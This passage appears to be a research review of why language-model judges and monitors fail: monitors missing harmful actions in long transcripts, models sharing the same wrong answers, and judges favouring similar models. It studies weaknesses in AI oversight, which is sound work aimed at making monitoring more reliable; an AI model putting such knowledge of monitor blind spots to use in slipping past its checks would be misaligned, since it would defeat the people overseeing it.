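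In an earlier version of the test, Xu wrote the customer details by hand, and two leading language models independently approved all 40 items as impossible to decide from one transcript. But in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the wrong customer's value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could beat chance without understanding the task. Correcting this overturned three of Xu's findings. The two models' agreement was no evidence that the test was sound, because both had missed the same flaw.

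### Longer transcripts

Xu also varied session length from 2 to 64 turns. Monitors that read a single transcript stayed at chance because TV was 0 at every length. Length mattered only when monitors had a second run and the comparison rule. Of the seven monitors tested this way, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-72B lost up to 39 points between the shortest and longest sessions and ended barely above chance. The other five, including the cheap GPT-4o-mini, stayed level or improved by up to 9 points.

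The average over the seven monitors declines smoothly with length, though no individual monitor follows that pattern. The results on short sessions also didn't indicate which two would fail, so a team has to test its own monitor on sessions as long as those it will see in use. Frontier models also miss more harmful actions in very long transcripts than in short ones.

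## What predicts shared wrong answers across 350 models

A judge that reads its evidence well can still be a poor check if it fails on the same items as the model it judges. Kim and colleagues measured how often pairs of language models, drawn from more than 350, give the same wrong answers, and which features of a pair go with more agreement.

Kim and colleagues used three sets of answers. The first comes from a leaderboard run by HuggingFace, a website that hosts open models, and covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. The second comes from Helm, a Stanford University leaderboard, where 71 open and commercial models answered 14,042 questions with four options. For the third, they had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and they rated a quarter of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

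The measure for the multiple-choice questions was how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Random choice among the wrong options would give a rate of one third on Helm and 0.127 on HuggingFace. The HuggingFace rate is slightly more than one in nine because some questions have fewer than ten options.

The actual averages were 0.60 on Helm and 0.423 on HuggingFace. Every pair of models on HuggingFace exceeded the chance rate, as did 97.5% of pairs on Helm. For the résumés, Kim and colleagues correlated the gaps between each model's ratings and the human ratings, and a typical pair of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. That figure is harder to interpret because if the human rater was too harsh on a résumé, both models appear too generous by the same amount, which raises the correlation even if they share no errors.

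### Company, architecture, size and accuracy

Kim and colleagues used a regression to estimate how agreement between two models changes with one feature while the other features in the regression stay the same. On HuggingFace, two models from the same company agreed on 6.6 percentage points more of their shared errors, and two with the same base architecture agreed on 7.6 points more. Agreement also rose by about 2 points for each standard deviation decrease in the size gap between the models. On Helm, where size and architecture are often secret, a shared company added 2.2 points. On the résumés, the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from zero.

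Accuracy also predicted shared errors. The table shows the agreement on errors, in percent, that the coefficients imply for two models from different companies when all other features are at their averages.

| Accuracy of the two models | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Both average | 40 | 60 |
| Both one SD above average | 45 | 74 |
| Both one SD below average | 39 | 52 |
| One above, one below | 38 | 58 |

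On Helm, accuracy made far more difference than whether the models came from the same company. On HuggingFace, accuracy mattered less, and two weak models agreed about as often as two average ones. Kim and colleagues also repeated the analysis with every question that at least one of the two models had missed. On HuggingFace, two weak models then agreed exactly as much as two strong ones, and only pairs of unequal accuracy agreed less. On Helm, stronger pairs still agreed more. The finding that better models share more errors is therefore firmer for Helm, while on HuggingFace it may be more accurate to say that models of similar ability share more errors.

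The last row of the table most resembles a small judge paired with a large model. When both models in such a pair are wrong, they give the same wrong answer less often than two strong models do, and the difference in size should lower the agreement a little further. But a weaker judge also makes more errors of its own.

### Why the regression does not identify causes

These associations may not be causal. Accurate models tend to be larger, newer and trained on more text, and any of these could make their errors alike. Many of the 349 models are versions that users fine-tuned from a few base models, so two models with the same architecture may also share pretraining data and even most of their weights. Together, the features explain 34% of the variation between pairs on HuggingFace and 61% on Helm.

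The measure could produce part of the accuracy effect, because it compares each pair of models only on the questions both miss, and those differ from pair to pair. Suppose that some questions are ordinary, with three equally attractive wrong options, and others are traps, with one very tempting wrong option. Two models that miss the same question choose the same wrong answer a third of the time if it is ordinary and 90% of the time if it is a trap. If two weak models both miss ordinary questions that make up 20% of the test and traps that make up another 10%, they agree on 52% of their shared errors. If two strong models both miss ordinary questions that make up 2% of the test and traps that make up 8%, they agree on 79%. Both pairs agree at the same rate on each kind of question, but traps make up more of the strong pair's shared errors. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers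 may be closer to the right one and attract better models.

Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect. If the key is wrong on 2% of questions and two models both answer these correctly, the measure counts each one as a shared error on which the models agree. These questions make up a fifteenth of the shared errors if both models miss the same 30% of the test, but two fifths if they miss the same 5%.

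The reported uncertainty is also too small. The HuggingFace regression treats 60,726 pairs as independent observations, but each model appears in 348 of them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, show that the main part of the uncertainty shrinks with the number of models, not the number of pairs. In their data on 38 recent models, 61 to 85% of the variation in shared errors came from differences in how many errors each model tended to share with all the others. The large effects on HuggingFace would probably remain after correcting for this, but the 2.2-point effect of a shared company on Helm might not.

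### A judge that marks by its own answer

Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges without a reference answer. Each judge used its own answers as the key, so the score it gave another model was the share of questions on which the two agreed:

judged accuracy = P(both right) + P(both wrong, same answer)

The model's true accuracy is P(both right) + P(model right, judge wrong). Subtracting this from the judged accuracy gives the amount by which the judge inflates the score:

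inflation = P(both wrong, same answer) − P(model right, judge wrong)

If a judge is right on 80% of questions, a model is right on 70%, and both are right on 62%, then only the model is right on 8%, only the judge is right on 18%, and both are wrong on 12%. If they give the same wrong answer on a share *a* of that 12%, the inflation is 12*a* − 8 points. If they swap roles, it is 12*a* − 18 points. The table also shows the share of the model's wrong answers that the judge passes.

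| Agreement on shared errors | Judge 80%, model 70%: inflation (points) | Wrong answers passed (%) | Judge 70%, model 80%: inflation (points) | Wrong answers passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −4.0 | 13 | −14.0 | 20 |
| 0.6 | −0.8 | 24 | −10.8 | 36 |
| 0.9 | +2.8 | 36 | −7.2 | 54 |

With the stronger judge, inflation is zero when agreement is two thirds. The judge still gives the wrong verdict on 16% of the answers, passing wrong answers in 8% of all cases and failing right ones in another 8%. These errors cancel out in the average score, so an accurate average doesn't show that the individual verdicts are accurate, and a monitor depends on those verdicts.

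The weaker judge is like a small model checking a large one. It marks the large model down on the 18% of questions that the large model gets right and the judge gets wrong. At an agreement of 0.6, it flags about 31% of all answers, but more than half of the flagged answers are correct. It also passes 36% of the wrong answers. This judge would give a perfect model a score of only 70% and an exact copy of itself 100%.

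Such a judge can also overrate a stronger model. If it missed every question the model missed, both would be wrong on 20% of questions and the model alone would be right on 10%. An agreement of 0.6 would then inflate the model's score by 2 points. In Kim and colleagues' data, however, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was often especially large for weaker models from the judge's own company. The judges on Helm were their companies' best models, so none was a small judge in the usual sense. Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error separately for each combination of judge and model, on questions with known answers.

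Less overlap in errors helps a judge catch wrong answers, but it can also make the judge underrate the model. If the errors of the 80% judge and the 70% model were independent, both would be wrong on 6% of questions and only the judge would be wrong on 14%. At an agreement of 0.6 when both are wrong, the judge would pass 12% of the model's wrong answers instead of 24%, but it would underrate the model by 10.4 points instead of 0.8. This is usually a good tradeoff for a monitor, and a developer who only wants the average score can correct the bias with a sample of human labels.

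Accuracy can also matter more than having models that make different errors. Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings to simulate employers who choose applicants with the help of language models. Employers who each used the latest model from an AI company hired the best-suited applicants more reliably than employers who picked models at random, even though the latest models' errors were more correlated.

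The formula describes a judge that only compares answers. A judge that also reads the model's working may recognise a right answer it would not have found itself, or accept a wrong one because the argument is persuasive, so it can make fewer or more errors than the formula predicts.

### Wrong options that tempt every model

The chance rates of 1/3 and 0.127 are calculated as if all the wrong options were equally attractive, but test writers choose wrong options that look right to someone with a common misconception. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) tested ten models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,202 four-option questions for which they had records of students' answers. When a model was wrong, it picked the wrong option that students chose most often 49 to 59% of the time. The smallest model did so in 52% of its errors and the largest in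 59%.

Two models that followed these rates independently would give the same wrong answer to about 38 to 44% of the questions they both missed, which is above 33% but well below the 60% on Helm. The comparison is rough because the questions differ. It probably understates how strongly some wrong options attract language models, since they can favor an option for reasons that don't apply to students.

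Tieman and Markou correct more directly for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. They had 38 models answer questions from ten public tests, five times per question. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match. They combined this estimate with the pair's own error rates to get an expected rate of shared wrong answers. Pairs shared wrong answers more often than expected, by about 14% of the largest possible excess. The models include recent ones such as GPT-5.6, so shared errors have not disappeared since Kim and colleagues collected their data.

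This correction removes too much when an option tempts all models because they learned the same falsehood from the same websites, since it counts that as temptation. It also removes too little, because the expected rate assumes that the two models fail on unrelated sets of questions. The excess therefore still includes shared wrong answers on questions that are hard for every model. Tieman and Markou note that their measure does not separate these two effects.

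Weak models can also agree because they guess in the same way. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern in the errors of 24 models was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letter when the options were rotated. The pattern depended mostly on Llama-3.2-1B, so it matters for the smallest judges but can hardly explain why the best models on Helm agree.

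### Shared errors without options to choose from

Questions that ask for a number avoid both problems. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open models, 11 of them with fewer than 15 billion parameters, for 529 quantities that one can only estimate roughly. Each model answered each question about 350 times, which averages out the randomness in single answers. The researchers measured errors in powers of ten.

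All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which by itself makes their errors correlate. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend and limited the influence of extreme values, the average errors of two models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. An audit of the answer key found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the questions, too few to explain the result. Models from the same family were not detectably more alike than models from different families, though with 15 models only a large difference would have been detectable. These results rule out the multiple-choice format as the sole cause of shared errors. They are compatible with shared gaps in knowledge and with questions that would mislead anyone.

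Forecasts seem to show even more overlap. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of "yes" for 568 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The errors of the three pairs of models correlated at 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Spiro also removed the questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence, because they may have seen the outcomes in training. The average correlation then rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.78.

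Most of this correlation need not come from the models, because both errors in each pair include the same outcome. Suppose the answer to half of the questions is "yes" and two forecasters answer with independent random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts have a variance of 0.083, so the errors correlate at 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75.

The models forecast much better than random numbers would, so a fairer comparison uses the mean squared error of the website's human forecasters, which is 0.084, about half of the models' 0.16 to 0.18. If the 0.084 comes from events that nobody could foresee, and the models' further errors were independent, their total errors would correlate at about 0.5. The actual correlation is 0.77, which requires the further errors to correlate at roughly 0.5 as well. This is a rough estimate, and some of the overlap may come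 from recent news that the human forecasters could follow and the models' prompts left out. The models still share a substantial error, partly because all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

Spiro suggests overlapping web text, similar post-training and the common transformer architecture as causes, but does not try to separate their effects. Across five topics, the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, which points to the text as a cause. But five data points are weak evidence, and the resemblance disappeared on later questions.

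### Training data and architecture

Shared text can cause shared errors only if training preserves the mistakes in it. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), Krestnikov tested when this happens by training small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. A model with 86 million parameters gave it 59% when the mistakes were random. When the mistakes all followed one consistent false rule, the share was 49% for solutions of equal length, so the model did not favor the correct solution.

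Random mistakes therefore tend to cancel in training, at least in the largest of these four models, while a consistent falsehood can survive. A popular misconception on the web is a consistent falsehood, and every developer who collects the same pages would train it into a model. Krestnikov's models are tiny, though, and he also found a false rule that the model partly rejected, so consistency is not the only thing that matters.

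Evidence from commercial models is more indirect. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) collected 12,000 answers to questions about writing systems from models made by four companies. The models departed from the evidence in nearly the same ways, with correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. The paper attributes this to shared training text, since the companies' architectures and training methods differ. This is an inference by elimination, and similar post-training or the wording of the questions could also produce the correlations.

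In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a transformer and two alternative architectures, Mamba and RWKV, on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds each. From the 80th of 4,000 training steps onwards, the log-probabilities that any two of these models gave to words correlated at 0.93 or more.

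The high correlation at step 80 may not show that only data matter, whatever the architecture, because models at that stage have learned little beyond which words are common. A combination of word frequency, common five-word sequences and similarity of meaning to the preceding text explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions. Two models can agree on all of these and still answer a hard question differently. The models studied were also small, with 130 to 169 million parameters.

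Changing the training data also made little difference by this measure. Models trained on two different collections of English text went through the same phases, first matching the frequency of single words and later that of longer sequences. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may shape this development more than anything else. If so, it would be another cause of shared behaviour, and choosing models from different developers would not avoid it. The next section covers Goel and colleagues' comparison of Mamba models with transformers, which measures answers to questions instead.

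Two older experiments did measure errors. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) counted how often exactly one of two models classified a test example correctly. This happened more often the more their training differed, from only a new random start to a different dataset. *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora* (2022) compared language models of similar accuracy and found that those with different pretraining data differed more often in which examples they got right than those with the same data. Both results support the view that different data make errors more independent. In the 2022 experiment, however, the extra independence was of little practical use, because combining models with different pretraining data improved accuracy no more than combining models with the same data.

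Sharing a pretrained model had only a slight effect on whether classifications matched in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025), which fine-tuned each of several pretrained models on several subsets of data. A shared pretrained model scored between 51 and 54% as a predictor of matching classifications, where 50% means no effect. Shared fine-tuning data had even less effect. The measure covers both right and wrong classifications, so it may hide a larger effect on errors.

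In theory, a shared pretrained model can do much more harm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) considers models that developers fine-tune separately from one pretrained model, the *backbone*. If a model fine-tuned from a given backbone errs on an item with probability *q*, two models from the same backbone both err with an average probability of E[*q*²]. For two models from separately trained backbones, the average probability is (E[*q*])², which is never larger.

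Suppose that one base model in five has a knowledge gap that makes each model built on it err half of the time, and that the other base models cause no errors. Each model then has a 10% chance of erring. Two models built on different base models both err 1% of the time, while two built on the same one both err 5% of the time. Repeating the fine-tuning does not generally repair such a gap. A team that fine-tunes its monitor and its assistant from the same base model therefore risks shared errors, even if it trains the two on entirely different examples.

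None of these experiments varies data and architecture independently in large language models and counts shared wrong answers. The evidence for data is better because it includes a mechanism and experiments that measured errors, but nobody can yet say what fraction of the 60% on Helm comes from data.

### Post-training and distillation

There is even less evidence about the effect of post-training. Similar rewards could teach different companies' models similar mistakes, such as a bias towards "yes" in forecasts. The comparisons described here use finished models, so they cannot separate this effect from that of pretraining.

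*Distillation*, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, could link models from different companies in ways that leaderboards don't record. In the most striking case in Kim and colleagues' data, text-unicorn, from Google, and palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which were about 22% of the test. By comparison, two Llama models, one built on a text model closely related to the other, agreed on 97%. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the Google and Writer models. The match could come from a common origin or from a mistake in how the leaderboard recorded the answers.

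A team that buys access to two models usually cannot examine any of this. Tieman and Markou therefore tried to predict shared errors from ordinary text. They collected 50 responses from each model to 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed the responses of two models together, as in a zip file. The more patterns two texts share, the smaller the combined file. They then subtracted the part of the result that depends only on how often each character occurs.

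The excess of shared wrong answers averaged 0.167 among the model pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 among those with the least similar. The relation had the same direction on all ten tests, but the uncertainty range included zero on six of them. It was also modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Without the subtraction, the sign reversed. A team that has even a few hundred questions with known answers would do better to give them to both models and count the shared errors.

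## Judges that score similar models higher

Kim and colleagues found that a judge without a reference answer accepts mistakes it shares with another model. Goel and colleagues measured how strongly a judge's scores rise with its similarity to the model it judges. They also tested whether similarity matters when one model trains another, and whether models become more alike as they improve. They measured similarity with CAPA, the refinement of error consistency mentioned in the introduction.

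### Calculating CAPA

CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option of a multiple-choice question. It starts from the *observed agreement*, the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. To compute it, we multiply the two models' probabilities for each option, add up the products for each question, and average these sums over all questions.

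The *expected agreement* is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. Let a₁ and a₂ be the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and m the number of options. Then

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)

The term a₁a₂ is the chance that both pick the right option. The rest is the chance that both pick the same wrong one, if unrelated models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is the excess agreement as a share of the most that is possible:

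CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions and two options, A and B.

| Question | Right option | Model 1 (A, B) | Model 2 (A, B) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66 |
| 2 | B | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56 |

The observed agreement is the average, 0.61. Both models give the right option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is therefore 0.105/0.495 = 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, because both models give A the higher probability each time and are therefore right and wrong on the same questions.

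With more options, CAPA also depends on whether the models choose the same wrong option. Suppose two models answer four questions with four options each, always with full confidence. Both get the same two questions right, so the expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/3 = 0.33. If they also choose the same wrong options on the other two questions, CAPA is 1. If they choose different wrong options, the observed agreement is 0.5 and CAPA is 0.25.

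One drawback of CAPA is that it also depends on confidence. An exact copy of Model 1 in the table would have a CAPA of only 0.49 with the original, because answers sampled from two unsure models often differ. Two models' CAPA can therefore rise just because they become surer of the answers they already preferred. Goel and colleagues also calculated a version that uses only each model's chosen answer, which avoids this problem.

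As with the phi coefficient, neither version shows why two models agree. Besides the causes already described, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) mentions that both models may have seen the same test questions in training.

### The judging experiment

Nine open models from four families served as judges. Four were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the others had 27 to 72 billion. The judges marked answers from 39 models with 135 million to 72 billion parameters, and no judge marked its own answers. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Qwen2.5-32B, one of the judges, selected 8,707 that make sense without their answer options.

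Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in free text. The multiple-choice answers were used to measure the model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. The judge marked each free-text answer right or wrong without seeing the options or a reference answer.

The share of a model's answers that a judge marked right correlated with CAPA at 0.84 on average. Some of this correlation is expected because accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble a capable judge, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The table's partial correlation is the correlation between score and similarity that remains after this control. The last two columns give regression estimates of how many percentage points a model's score rises when one feature increases and the other stays the same.

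| Judge | Partial correlation | Rise per 0.1 of CAPA | Rise per 10 points of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.60 | 5.9 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 11.5 | 5.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.60 | 8.2 | 4.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.65 | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.65 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.43 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.45 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.35 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.42 | 4.7 | 10.4 |

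A judge that measured accuracy perfectly would have 0 in the third column and 10 in the last. The small judges are further from these values than most of the large judges, so their scores depend more on similarity and less on whether the answers are right. Judges favoring models from their own developer can't fully explain this, because Ministral-8B scored no models from its own developer and still had a partial correlation of 0.60.

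The control for accuracy has a weakness, however. The multiple-choice accuracies come from a leaderboard on which models answered without reasoning first, whereas the judges marked free-text answers that models gave after reasoning. Most models did somewhat worse in free text, but the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models did particularly well. Five of the nine judges belong to those two families. If such a judge gave models from its own family higher scores because their free-text answers were better, this would appear in the regression as a bias towards similar models.

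In Goel and colleagues' opening example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's free-text answers right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although their multiple-choice accuracies were 41% and 51%. The difference between the two models' accuracies may have been smaller in free text. Goel and colleagues also had a panel of five judges with reference answers vote on every free-text answer. Judged by the panel's votes, the judges without references passed too many wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B was too lenient with models of every level, and Qwen2.5-72B mainly with strong ones. The regression would better test how much of this leniency comes from similarity if it used the panel's marks to measure accuracy.

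### Shared mistakes or favouritism

Goel and colleagues compare the effect to the *affinity bias* of human recruiters, who prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge with no such preference would produce much the same results if it graded each answer against its own, as Kim and colleagues' judges did.

If a judge and a model each answer half of a set of ten-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is 0.25 + 0.25/9 = 0.28. The judge's score for the model is their observed agreement, which by the definition of CAPA is 0.28 + 0.72 × CAPA. A rise of 0.1 in CAPA therefore adds 7.2 points to the score, near the middle of the range that Goel and colleagues found (4.1 to 11.5). With the same judge, a 10-point rise in the model's accuracy would add only about 4 points. The same rise adds between 4 and the ideal 10 points with the small judges, and close to 10 with most of the large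 ones.

Shared mistakes are therefore enough to explain an effect of about this size. Whether the cause is shared mistakes or a bias toward a certain kind of answer matters little to a team that only wants to know how many wrong answers the judge accepts, but it affects the remedy. Giving the judge a correct reference answer would fix most shared mistakes, but a bias could remain wherever the judge has discretion.

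*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises a similar objection to studies of *self-preference*, the tendency of judges to favour their own output. A judge that prefers its own wrong answer may just be confused by a hard question. The paper therefore proposes using as a baseline how often the judge prefers a wrong answer that another model of similar ability gave to the same question. Only the excess over this baseline counts as self-preference. But models of similar ability often make similar mistakes, so the baseline would hide some of the effect that Goel and colleagues describe.

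### Open-ended answers and newer judges

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested for favouritism on open-ended requests, where judges choose the better of two answers. For each of 194 prompts, judges from four model families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), one per family, compared answers from every pair of these families in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in total.

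Awuni and colleagues separate bias from quality better than a regression does, because they compare the support that different judges gave the same answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support and the other three judges gave them 54.4% on average, an excess of 7.6 points. The Qwen judge's own scores show a larger gap of 16 points, since it gave the other families' answers only 46.0% on average, but Qwen's answers were also the best by the panel's overall verdict. For Yi, whose answers were the weakest, the gap within the judge's own scores was about zero, and the excess over the other judges was again 7.6 points.

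Across all four families, support was 6.7 points higher when the judge came from the same family. Controlling for quality with human verdicts did not reduce the effect. The effect was 4.6 points with judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 6.6 points in a separate run with four judges of that size, so small judges were no more biased than large ones here.

Judges were more likely to support answers that were more predictable to them, but the answers' general similarity in meaning and style did not predict support. Judges gave tokens in answers from their own model family about twice the probability they gave tokens in other answers. Controlling for predictability cut the estimated family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, since good answers may also be easier to predict.

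The judges also reversed 55% of their choices when the answers changed places. A reversed choice counts as a tie and cannot show family preference, so the average effect of 6.7 points is smaller than it would be for consistent judges. When Awuni and colleagues kept only consistent choices, the effect was 21 points, but that selection also changes the mix of judges and questions.

Evidence from newer vendor models is less clear. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 judge responses from one another's families. Judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family, after controlling for how strict each judge was and which model wrote the response.

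*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did not consistently give higher scores to their own family's explanations of how parts of neural networks work. For accuracy on a task, the GPT explanations scored 0.73 with GPT-5.4 as judge and 0.67 with Gemini, while the Gemini explanations scored 0.90 with Gemini and 0.85 with GPT-5.4. These differences would fit a family effect of about 0.05. But for the quality of descriptions, Gemini gave both sets higher scores than GPT-5.4 did, by 0.10 for the GPT explanations and 0.07 for its own.

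### Learning from a weaker model

Similarity may also matter when a small model teaches a larger one. *Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when a strong model trains on labels from a weaker model and ends up more accurate than its teacher. Burns and colleagues introduced this set-up, using the weak teacher to stand in for people who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

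Goel and colleagues used four teacher models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three student models with 7 to 9 billion. They fine-tuned each teacher on the true answers to half of a task's training examples and had it label the other half. They then trained a student on those labels. The training also rewarded the student for keeping to its own confident predictions, so it didn't have to copy every label. They paired every teacher with every student on 15 tasks, each reduced to a choice between two answers, for a total of 180 runs.

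On average, the students started at 75.1% accuracy and the teachers at 79.2%. Training on the teachers' labels raised the students' accuracy to 82.5%, while training on true answers instead raised it to 86.3%.

Students gained more from training when they were less similar to their teachers beforehand (a correlation of −0.85). Controlling for the difference in accuracy between student and teacher weakens the correlation to −0.35. Similarity also varied mostly between tasks rather than between pairs of models, so the 180 runs amount to far fewer independent observations.

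Another comparison shows more directly that students learned from their teachers. On test questions that the teacher got right and a student trained on true answers got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42% of the time. On questions that both the teacher and the other student got wrong, it was right only about 12% of the time, roughly what random changes between training runs would produce. On questions that the teacher got wrong and the other student got right, it was right 72% of the time, so it avoided many of the teacher's mistakes.

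*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation, using the example of recognising a car's brand. A weak teacher judges by the overall design, while a strong student can use the logo. The teacher's mistakes depend on design details almost unrelated to the logo, so they look like random noise to the student and average out over many examples. If the student used the same features as the teacher, it would learn the mistakes too. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) likewise ties the student's advantage over its teacher to the expected *misfit*, or disagreement, between the two.

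However, a teacher needs more than a difference from its student to be useful. Goel and colleagues also tried three weaker teachers, which made the students worse on some tasks. These teachers were less accurate than the students had been before training, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. The remaining teachers were small, but after fine-tuning they were better at the tasks than the untrained students. A small judge that is worse at a task than the model it supervises is more like the excluded teachers. The benefit also depends on averaging over thousands of labels, which a monitor of single answers can't do.

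### More capable models make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues tested whether models grow more alike as they improve. They sorted 130 models from the HuggingFace leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and averaged each model's CAPA with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. It rose in all 14 MMLU-Pro subjects and in most BIG-Bench Hard tasks.

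The version of CAPA that uses only the chosen answers also rose, so growing confidence does not fully explain the increase. But a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions showed no clear trend.

Part of the rise may come from differences in how hard the questions are. CAPA calculates the agreement expected between unrelated models as if all questions were equally hard. Suppose that half of a four-option test is easy and half is hard. Two weak models that guess on every question have a CAPA of 0. Two strong models are each right on 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. If they are otherwise unrelated, they agree on 81% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, or 53% overall. Their expected agreement is 41%, so their CAPA is 0.20, even though all they have in common is that the same questions are hard for both.

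Goel and colleagues tested whether question difficulty explains why similarity rises with model ability by grouping questions according to how many models got them right. Average similarity was about the same in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions, and they conclude that difficulty does not explain the trend. But they averaged over models of all abilities, so the test doesn't show whether similarity still rises with ability among questions of equal difficulty.

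Kim and colleagues' results from the same leaderboard suggest that difficulty matters, because pairs of strong models agreed on their shared errors only a little more often than pairs of weak ones. CAPA also counts whether two models miss the same questions, which may explain much of its rise. A preference for certain answer letters, which Ali found in Llama-3.2-1B, could also affect CAPA, but it would mostly make weak models look more alike and so weaken the trend.

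CAPA rose more steeply for instruction-tuned models than for base models. Goel and colleagues suggest this is because developers tune their models on similar instructions. They also note that the instruction-tuned models were overconfident, which raises CAPA and may be another reason.

They also tested whether a different architecture would make models less alike. A transformer compares each token with all earlier ones, while a Mamba model carries forward a running summary of the text. The table gives the CAPA of a Falcon Mamba model and a Falcon3 transformer, from the same developer, with two transformers from other companies. All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and similar accuracy.

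| Compared with | Falcon Mamba | Falcon3 transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Mistral v0.3, base | 0.011 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1, instruction-tuned | 0.067 | 0.173 |
| Mistral v0.3, instruction-tuned | 0.058 | 0.158 |

The two Falcon models had a CAPA of 0.062 with each other as base models and 0.111 after instruction tuning. Both figures are higher than Mamba's similarity to the outside models, so Goel and colleagues infer that training data and fine-tuning may matter more than architecture. But in all four comparisons with outside models, Mamba's similarity was less than half the Falcon transformer's. Architecture could explain this, or the two Falcon models may differ in their training. One Mamba model in two versions is too little evidence to settle the question, but the comparison gives no reason to dismiss architecture as a source of variety.

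*Agreement Overstates Evidence* found the same trend in recent models that judged 400 pairs of responses from RewardBench 2. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91 to 93% accurate, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open judges with an average accuracy of 66%. Adjusting for how hard the pairs were for the small judges made almost no difference. But this adjustment may remove little of the effect of difficulty, because pairs that are hard for a small model are not necessarily hard for a frontier one.

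As with the leaderboard results, wrong labels could account for a good part of the gap. If 4% of the labels were wrong and the judges' errors were otherwise independent, the correlation between two judges' errors would be about 0.43 if both had 92% measured accuracy, but only 0.02 if both had 66%. Wrong labels matter less for the MMLU-Pro results, because even a 70-billion-parameter model missed about half of those questions, so a few wrong labels would make up a small share of its errors.

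The paper also tested whether training on preferences makes judges' errors more alike. Three small models were trained with reinforcement learning for 100 steps on about 200 pairs, and their average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. Commercial models go through far longer post-training, so this result is weak evidence about them.

### A judge that is different but weaker

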